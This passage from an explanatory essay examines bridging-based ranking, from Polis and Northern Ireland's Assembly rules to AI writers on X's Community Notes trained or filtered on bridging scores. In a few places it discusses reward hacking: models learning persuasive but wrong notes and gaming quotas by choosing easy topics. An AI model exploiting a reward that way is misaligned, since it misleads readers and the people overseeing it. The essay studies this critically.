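The ranks also give each group equal influence, whatever its size. The organisers used an instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices, and averaged the shares of first choices across the three groups. They also scored each statement, giving it one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place and so on. The ceasefire demand averaged 0.88. Anyone who didn't rank it first gave it at most half a point, so at least about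 three quarters of participants must have ranked it first, counting the groups equally.

In both lists, the statement that participants ranked as their second priority had the lowest agreement, so ranking by agreement alone would have put it last. The statement with the most agreement across both lists, on self-determination, came fourth in its list. Konya and colleagues warn that bridging scores may favour bland statements, because people agree more easily on those than on concrete proposals.

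The agreement is impressive given the circumstances, but the participants had chosen to take part and were all peacebuilders. Konya and colleagues say that the results don't represent Israelis and Palestinians in general, and they don't report how many statements came from each bridging score. The project had no comparison group, so it shows that the two approaches can work together but doesn't show that either would have failed alone.

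### Unionists, nationalists and others in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland has used groups defined in advance for much longer. Under the Belfast (Good Friday) Agreement of 1998, members of its Assembly register as unionist (in favour of remaining in the United Kingdom), nationalist (in favour of a united Ireland) or other. Members who don't choose count as "other", according to a Human Rights Commission paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

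Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, but key decisions need "cross-community support". Thirty members from at least two parties can also require it for other decisions by signing a petition of concern. A proposal can get cross-community support in two ways. *Parallel consent* requires a majority of all members voting, a majority of the unionists voting and a majority of the nationalists voting. A *weighted majority* requires 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists.

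The table applies both tests to an invented assembly of 36 unionists, 36 nationalists and 18 others, in which every member votes. The last column shows the reform that critics most often propose, which requires support from 60% of all members, regardless of designation.

| Unionists in favour | Nationalists in favour | Others in favour | Share of all members | Parallel consent | Weighted majority | 60% of all members |
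|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 64% | yes | yes | yes |
| 36 | 36 | 0 | 80% | yes | yes | yes |
| 15 | 36 | 18 | 77% | no | yes | yes |
| 14 | 36 | 18 | 76% | no | no | yes |
| 36 | 0 | 18 | 60% | no | no | yes |

In this assembly, 22 unionists can block a proposal that everyone else supports, although they are less than a quarter of the members. The 18 others can't block one on their own, even if they are unanimous, but their votes count towards the overall total and can tip a close decision.

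This mattered less when few members were "other". In a House of Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Act 1998* (2022), one MP noted that eight of 108 members were "other" in 1998, and 18 of 90 in 2022. The same MP complained that the Assembly had failed to elect a Speaker in May 2022 even though 72% of members voting had supported the candidate. In 1998, 71% of voters had backed the Agreement, and people took that as proof of sufficient consensus.

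The Alliance Party, whose members sit as "other", argues that the system disenfranchises a growing number of people. In its *Designation system at Stormont creates democratic deficit, says Armstrong*, one of its members points to a simple-majority vote on the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit trade arrangement. She says it was the first major issue on which the votes of "others" counted the same as everyone else's. Professor Wilford raised another objection in evidence published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, suggesting that registering members by community may entrench the division.

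The main argument against a plain 60% rule is that unionists and others can pass a proposal without a single nationalist vote, as in the last row of the table. Haughey (2022) pointed out that this was close to happening in the real Assembly, where unionists and others together held 59% of the votes. He explained that a plain weighted majority prevents one community from deciding alone but doesn't ensure that both consent. That is a weaker guarantee than bridging is supposed to provide.

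Polls suggest that the public would accept the change. McCaffrey and Graham (2026), in *Public opinion on the Northern Ireland Assembly and Executive*, cite a 2022 poll in which 61.7% agreed that support from 60% of all members should be enough, and only 7.2% disagreed. But they also pass on a warning that a similar question from 2021 didn't mention any alternative, so people who agreed may not have been choosing a weighted majority over the present rule. Opinion was evenly divided in another survey about abolishing cross-community votes, even though the question was worded as a complaint that these votes let one side block key decisions.

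Reform is difficult because the groups that have a veto under the rule must consent to changing it. In December 2025 a majority of the Assembly backed an Alliance motion calling for reform, but every unionist who voted opposed it, according to agendaNi's *Support for Assembly reform widespread*. According to a column in The Irish Times, Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, wants to keep the system, and its opposition is enough to stop a change. The UK Parliament could impose a change, but the column doubts that it would be wise to do so without nationalist consent.

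The stability of groups defined in advance is also a weakness. A program that inferred groups from the members' votes might have detected a third group as that group grew from 7% to 20% of the Assembly. A platform that adopts a fixed list should decide how to revise it before any group on the list has a veto over the revision.

### Who makes the list, and who gets a veto?

Ovadya and Thorburn would ideally leave decisions about bridging to the people affected, for example through citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. A list of groups drawn up this way would have more legitimacy than one chosen by a company. But a group that makes up 3% of the population would average three seats in an assembly of 100, and the other members might not see why it should be on the list. The organisers of the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues had representatives of all sides review key steps. That approach works only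 after someone has decided what the sides are.

Adding more groups protects more people, but it also makes agreement harder to find, partly because of sampling noise. Suppose 80% of every group agrees with a statement, but only ten people from each group vote. With three separate groups, there is a 32% chance that at least one shows agreement of 60% or less. With ten groups, the chance is 72%. A max-min score will reject many good statements if the groups are numerous and small.

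A platform can also give small groups extra weight without giving them a veto. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) mentions an approach used by Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. It builds on Lionel Penrose's idea of weighting each group by roughly the square root of its size. With 80 Blues and 20 Greens, the Greens would get a third of the total weight, compared with a fifth under one person, one vote and half if both groups counted equally. The Greens couldn't block a note alone, because the Blues could still outvote them.

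However the groups are listed, people within a group can still disagree. If refugees make up a tenth of a group and all reject a statement that everyone else in the group accepts, the group's agreement rate is 90%. Organisers can list refugees as a separate group, but they have to know in advance that refugees see the matter differently. An inferred axis might reveal such a split even if nobody suspected it, if enough people have voted on related statements.

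People can also lie about their group. The Blue activists who posed as Greens in the earlier example first had to spend months rating notes as Greens do. With declared groups, they would only have to tick the box for Green. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly declare their designation in public and have to seek re-election, but anonymous raters on a social network do neither.

Checking people's claims would deter such fraud but compromise their privacy, since religion, ethnicity and politics are sensitive and sometimes dangerous to disclose. Even without names, a combination of traits can identify a person. For example, three national groups, two genders, four age bands and three levels of religiosity make 72 combinations, so 120 participants would average fewer than two per combination. Konya and colleagues let people participate anonymously, limited the personal details they collected,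 and published no separate results for each side. This protected the participants, but it prevents outsiders from seeing which group agreed least with a statement.

### Overlapping communities

A person can be a Catholic, a trade unionist and a supporter of a right-wing party, and a single list of groups makes it hard to represent all three. These overlaps affect how much people have in common. *Finding Common Ground* (2026) studied "starter packs", which are lists of accounts to follow on the social network Bluesky, and found that two people's common ground increases with the number of distinct communities they share. Two people on opposite sides of a predefined divide may therefore have much in common, which makes their agreement less surprising than agreement between strangers who share nothing.

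Weyl and colleagues propose a social network in which communities can overlap. A community can be an explicit affiliation, such as an employer or a religion, or a cluster of people with similar attitudes. Each person can belong to many communities, and the overlap of two communities, such as Sikhs who live in Boston, is also a community. The platform gives each post a separate bridging score in each community, based on whether the post appeals across that community's two to seven main subgroups.

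A post can then bridge one community and divide another, and its label would show this. For example, a Republican might see that a post has wide support among Republicans but divides Americans as a whole. Divisive posts can also rank highly if they represent one side of a debate well, and the platform links them to posts from the other side. Weyl and colleagues call this "balancing", as distinct from bridging.

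The prominence of post *m* in the feed of person *p* is proportional to

$$\lambda(p)\,\psi(m;p)+\sum_{c}d(c;p)\,\lambda(c)\,\psi(m;c)$$

Here $\psi(m;c)$ is the post's score in community *c*, $d(c;p)$ is how important that community is to the person, and $\lambda(c)$ is the weight the community has paid for. The first term does the same for the person alone, treating their communities as subgroups that may disagree.

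Suppose somebody's devotion is 0.5 to their country, 0.3 to their party and 0.2 to their religion. If we ignore the first term and set every λ to 1, a post that scores 0.2 in the country, 0.9 in the party and 0.6 in the religion gets 0.49. A second post, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, gets 0.63 and ranks higher. If the party pays to triple its λ, the totals become 1.03 and 0.99, and the first post moves ahead. Weyl and colleagues want the platform to subsidise communities that can't pay, but an organised and wealthy community would still have a clear advantage.

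Their design answers several objections to fixed lists. Communities can form and change, and people can leave or decline to join. Each community can check membership in its own way, and people could prove they belong without revealing everything else about themselves. But someone still has to decide which communities are real and who speaks for them. The platform would accept an administrator for each community, which is easy for a city but hard for a protest movement such as #MeToo. Members could vote to replace their administrator.

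Small minorities are a harder problem. Weyl and colleagues assume that divisions between a community's main subgroups matter more than disagreement among small ones. A smear against a minority could then count as bridging the whole country if the minority isn't one of the main subgroups, which is the kind of outcome the Oversight Board warned about. The post would do badly in the minority's own community, but that wouldn't necessarily affect what other people see.

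The proposal remains untested. Weyl and colleagues say they haven't specified the mechanism fully enough to prove any of its properties, and they suggest starting with small experiments on existing platforms.

### Counting disagreement between pairs

Some methods don't define groups. YourView, an Australian forum for debating policy before the 2013 election, gave each participant a credibility score. According to Ovadya and Thorburn, the score depended mainly on how much support a person's comments got from people who disagreed with that person on the issue. Support from credible opponents counted for more, much as Google's original ranking gave more weight to links from highly ranked pages. The opponents could be different people on each issue, so YourView didn't need to divide participants into fixed groups.

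The same idea can be applied to notes by looking at pairs of raters. Let $d_{uv}$ be the share of past notes on which raters *u* and *v* disagreed, and let $a_{un}$ be 1 if *u* approves of note *n* and 0 otherwise. A simple score is

$$B(n)=\frac{\sum_{u<v} d_{uv}\,a_{un}\,a_{vn}}{\sum_{u<v} d_{uv}}$$

Two people contribute nothing if they have always agreed and the most if they have always disagreed. In the earlier example of four groups, with 60 political notes and 40 trust notes, people who differ only in politics have disagreed 60% of the time, those who differ only in trust 40%, and those who differ in both 100%.

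| Note | Pairwise score, equal groups | Pairwise score, 90 trusting and 10 distrusting raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Unclear | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plain | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With equal groups, the score separates all three notes, which a one-axis intercept can't do. But when trusting people make up nine tenths of the raters, the agency note scores higher than the plain note, as it did in the one-axis model. Most of the pairs with any history of disagreement then consist of a trusting left-wing person and a trusting right-wing person, and all of those pairs approve of the agency note. Pairwise scoring therefore still assumes that a note's raters are reasonably balanced. To correct an imbalance, the platform would have to know which kinds of people are missing, so it would again need to define groups.

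It also assumes that pairs of raters have rated some of the same items. In the June 2026 Community Notes data, only about one in 12,000 cells of the rater-by-note table contains a rating. If ratings were spread evenly, about one pair of raters in 60 would have rated a note in common. Real ratings cluster on popular notes, so the overlap is larger, but for most pairs a program would have to estimate their disagreement from other people's ratings. The usual method is a factor model, which requires choosing a number of axes.

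### Guarantees for any large group

A different approach protects every sufficiently large group of like-minded people without having to identify the groups. Halpern and colleagues sought such a guarantee for Polis. With 100 participants and a list of five statements, it requires that among any 20 people who all approve of the same statement, at least one approves of something on the list. The 20 don't need to share a religion, a postcode or any other recognized trait.

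If all the votes are known, a simple procedure is enough. It picks the statement with the most supporters among the remaining participants, sets those supporters aside, and repeats until it has picked five statements. Suppose 20 people who all support the same statement were still left at the end. Their statement was available at every step, so each chosen statement must have had at least 20 supporters among those who remained. The five steps would then have set aside all 100 participants, so those 20 people could not have been left.

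But this guarantee ensures representation, not bridging. With 80 Blues and 20 Greens, a list of four statements that only Blues like and one that only Greens like would satisfy it. In that respect it resembles the balancing in *Prosocial Media*. It is also of little use to Community Notes, where the decision is whether to show a single note. For a list of one, the guarantee applies only if all participants approve of the same statement. It also requires information about who approves of what, which is rarely available when most votes are missing.

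The guarantee is still useful for choosing which statements a consultation should report. The consultation could select some statements by bridging score and the rest by a proportional rule, so that a minority whose views nobody else shares would at least appear in the results.

### Scoring the text

A platform can also judge a post by what it says rather than by who approves of it. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest, for example, training a program to recognise contempt or dehumanising language and giving posts that contain either a lower ranking. They also list subtler signs of polarisation, such as generalised blame and replies that refer to opponents collectively as "you" or "they".

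A text score can rank a new post before anyone has rated it. It doesn't require a record of anyone's religion or politics, and it doesn't depend on which raters take part. It could also help with the bland statements that worry Konya and colleagues, who propose combining a bridging score with a measure of how concrete a statement is. A specific demand with 84% agreement could then rank above a platitude with 96%.

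But a text score depends on certain words reliably bringing people together or driving them apart. They may do so for some readers and not for others, and a phrase that sounds neutral in one country can be an insult in another. People also supply the examples used to train the program, so if most of those people belong to one side, their sense of what is contemptuous becomes the standard for everyone. Writers can learn to avoid the phrases that lower their score. The program might also miss a polite smear against a minority, or penalize an angry but accurate account of an injustice.

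## What happens when AI systems learn from bridging scores?

A publication rule can only choose among notes that people have written. If a one-axis model overrates a certain kind of note, the platform publishes too many notes of that kind, but it can't publish more than people write. Training an AI system on the same scores removes that limit, because training changes what the system writes.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes a language model more likely to produce texts that earn a high reward. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If training works perfectly, the model produces text *y* with probability

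$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability before training, $r(y)$ is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts out writing equal numbers of the agency notes and plain notes from the earlier example, and 90 of every 100 raters are trusting. The one-axis intercept is 0.9 for agency notes and 0.7 for plain notes, so a platform that publishes everything above 0.6 shows both kinds equally often. But a model trained on those intercepts, with β at 0.1, would write agency notes 88% of the time. If the reward were the two-axis intercept, which is 0.5 for agency notes, it would write them 12% of the time.

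Training an AI writer on bridging scores could also change which axis the program learns. On the invented platform with 60 political notes and 40 trust notes, the program learns a left–right axis. An AI writer trained on the resulting scores would avoid partisan notes, and might add 25 notes that divide people by trust. That would make 65 trust notes to 60 political ones, and the program would switch to a trust axis. Then a partisan note could earn a high reward whenever one party supplied most of its raters.

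This argument rests on the formulas alone. None of the studies below measured whether a model trained on bridging scores drifts towards content that divides people along a missing axis.

### The proposal to train on community feedback

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed letting AI systems write notes while people do all the rating. They also proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback", in which a reward model would predict how various types of users would rate a draft note. The system would then calculate the note intercept from those predicted ratings and use it as the reward.

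One advantage of predicted ratings over real ones is that a simulation can include 50 trusting and 50 distrusting people every time, whereas a live note is rated by whoever turns up. This balance would lower the agency note's intercept from 0.9 to 0.5, even with a single left–right axis. But it works only if somebody has thought to include trust among the types of users. If the types are only positions on the existing axis, the simulation leaves out the same divide as the original model.

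Li and colleagues also worry that a model will learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong ("helpfulness hacking"), and that all notes will converge on a bland, inoffensive style. To counter the second problem, they suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach. Neither concern covers a missing axis, because the agency note can be accurate and well written and still get its high score from a lopsided set of raters.

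### How X admits AI writers

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Anyone can connect a program to X's interface, but raters don't see its notes until its 50 most recent ones pass three checks. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. The third check uses a model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started this process, 32 had submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

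After that, the number of notes a program may submit depends on its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{helpful}-\text{not helpful}}{\text{helpful}+\text{not helpful}+\text{needs more ratings}}$$

Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict don't count toward the hit rate. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. On notes that would count, human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, so their hit rate, the difference between the two, is only 1.4%.

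The quota favours content that suits the bridging score even if no AI writer learns anything, because a writer that doubles its hit rate is allowed to write ten times as many notes. It also gives writers a reason to avoid subjects people disagree about. X publishes a far larger share of notes on scams than of notes on immigration, so a program that writes only about scams should earn a large quota much more easily.

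### How past ratings guide the largest AI writer

X's own team runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, through the same public interface and under the same quotas as everyone else's. Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A model trained on earlier outcomes predicts which posts are likely to get a published note, and the writer drops many of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok, a language model from the same company, each draft up to three notes. One of them, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data.
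3. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version.
4. Several filters reject weak drafts. One is a Grok model trained to predict whether X will publish the note. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
5. Once a note has three ratings, a deletion model checks it every minute and withdraws it if it looks unlikely to succeed.

Past verdicts, which come from one-axis models, thus affect which posts get a note, how the note is worded, which draft is published and how long it lasts. This is close to the 2025 proposal, but Miller and colleagues say only that CN Grok's training used information about what people had found helpful. They do not say that the reward was the intercept.

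The deletion model uses the axis directly, taking as input the number of each kind of rating from raters with positive, neutral and negative factors. If the first five people to rate the agency note all distrust the agency, the counts will look bad in every group and the program may delete the note. The live scoring system could have corrected for a bad start as more people rated the note, but a deleted note collects no more ratings.

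### AI notes reach the public more often, in most comparisons

The share of Community Notes written by AI grew quickly within months. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) attributed about 10% of notes to eight AI accounts. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In June, the Community Writer alone produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using 22% of ratings. A blind spot in that system would now affect about half of the notes the public sees.

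Three outside evaluations compared AI notes with human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street, covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studies "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions.

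| Evaluation | Period | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues, ordinary notes | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| De and colleagues, collaborative notes | February to May 2026 | 1.8% | – |

These rates depend on more than the quality of the notes. AI writers can choose posts on which a note is likely to succeed, which raises their rate. In the comparison by Li and Bakker, the AI notes usually arrived after the human ones and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When they recalculated the intercepts using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

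R Street prefers to count only notes that received a verdict. By that measure, 88.8% of AI-written notes and 68.5% of human-written notes were rated helpful. But the measure leaves out notes that X held back because their support came from one side, so it misses many of the cases in which a note failed to bridge.

Raters' main complaint about AI notes is that the post didn't need a note. In R Street's data, raters gave this as a reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some of the AI notes fact-checked jokes.

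### Nobody tested the second axis

When these evaluations examine agreement between different kinds of people, they sort raters by the single factor from X's model. Li and Bakker do this most carefully. They divided 42,521 raters into left, neutral and right groups, and found that in all three, the average AI note got a higher share of "helpful" ratings than the average human note.

The advantage varies a lot with raters' politics, though. In the paper's statistical model, which allows for differences between individual notes and raters, it is about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 rating scale for neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 for right-leaning ones. In a second version, which uses each rater's exact position, the advantage disappears at a factor of about 0.55 on the right and becomes a disadvantage beyond that. So AI notes may appeal more widely than human ones without appealing more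 to strongly right-leaning raters.

AI-written notes may still not appeal to people who distrust institutions. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 0.7%. Human writers were much more likely to cite posts on X. R Street found that AI accounts in general rely on established news outlets and fact-checkers. These are good sources by the usual standards, but notes that rely on them would probably divide people by how much they trust institutions.

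The AI writer's advantage was also largest on health and medicine and on conspiracy theories. Notes on COVID are among the furthest out on the second axis in Andreou and Sirivianos's map. The AI notes may explain medical evidence better, or they may have attracted more ratings from people who trust medical authorities. Sorting raters into left and right can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could check directly by using X's public ratings to compare how people at each end of the second axis rated AI and human notes.

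Written feedback might reveal objections that a score misses. De and colleagues used a language model to classify the suggestions people made on collaborative notes. Grok's revisions incorporated 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. Someone who distrusts an agency could therefore get a citation to it changed by criticising it as a source, although the study doesn't report which sources people criticised.

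The revisions raised the notes' intercepts on average, but those intercepts again came from the one-axis model, and fewer than half of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Intercepts rose less when suggestions came from people far from the centre of the axis. One would expect this if such people pull notes towards their own side, but the result doesn't cover people who are far from the centre on some other divide.

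### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

An earlier project used bridging to choose an AI system's principles rather than to score its outputs. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by a method called constitutional AI. A model revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution, and then uses the same list to judge which of two answers is better. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write such a list.

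The participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two opinion groups, although most statements had broad support in both. The organisers chose statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies the groups' agreement rates, and edited them into principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

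Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and their political leanings were similar. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic later added a principle on disability from this project to Claude 3's constitution.

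The experiment showed that a company can turn a public consultation into a working model. We can't learn much about bridging from it, because the two constitutions differed both in who wrote them and in how the organisers chose the principles. A better test would be to train a second model on the statements with the highest total approval in the same consultation. But because there were two groups and they mostly agreed, those statements might have been nearly the same as the ones with the highest bridging scores.

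Splitting people into two groups could also hide other divides, as in the earlier Polis example. But people can read a list of principles and object to it before training starts, whereas a reward model trained on thousands of bridging scores has no such list.

### What changes when people rate AI answers

Developers could apply the Community Notes formula to ratings of a chatbot's answers. The scores would still depend on who takes part, and the biggest divide in the data would still tend to become the axis, though the data would differ from Community Notes ratings.

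Many people rate the same note, but developers often collect only one judgement on each pair of AI answers. As with Note C in the first example, a single approval can't show whether an answer is excellent or merely partisan, so the program has to estimate the intercept and factor from the answer's text by pooling ratings of similar answers. It also needs raters who have judged comparable answers, and they are harder to find when raters live in different countries and write in different languages.

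Style is a bigger problem for AI answers than for notes, which are all short. Suppose 90 of every 100 questions are everyday requests, and approval of an answer differs by 40 percentage points between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. The other ten are political, and approval differs by 80 points between left and right. When the gaps are squared as before, a length axis removes more than twice as much error as a political one (90 × 0.16 = 14.4, against 10 × 0.64 = 6.4). The system would then reward answers of a length that everyone can tolerate, and settle political questions by majority vote.

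The answers that raters see also limit which divides can appear. Researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for Community Alignment, a dataset they released in 2025, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If every answer takes the same side of a divide, ratings can't show which side anyone is on. The researchers therefore had models write contrasting answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. For the same reason, counting axes in ordinary preference data could give too low a number. Training on a bridging score could worsen this, because each round would produce answers that differ less along the current axis.

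*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of ordinary reward models with the opinions of demographic groups on controversial topics. The models matched several groups poorly, and prompting them to adopt a group's perspective wasn't enough to fix this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models also agree less with human ratings when the answers are of similar quality. A bridging reward would often have to distinguish between such answers, because every group would rate the clearly bad ones low.

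Group-aware training addresses part of this. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, infers groups of people with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group. This protects a minority better than averaging across everyone would, if the method has identified that minority. As with Polis, the results depend on the number of groups and where their boundaries lie. Developers could instead use groups that raters declare, such as nationality or party, but these may not predict what a rater wants from an answer about grief or tax law.

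Community Notes also keeps people between the AI writer and the public, though this protection is imperfect. In October 2025, a draft note wrongly claimed that a clip of protests in Boston dated from 2017, and CJR reports that screenshots of it spread even though X never approved it. A chatbot trained on bridging scores, however, answers people directly, including on subjects that no rater ever judged.
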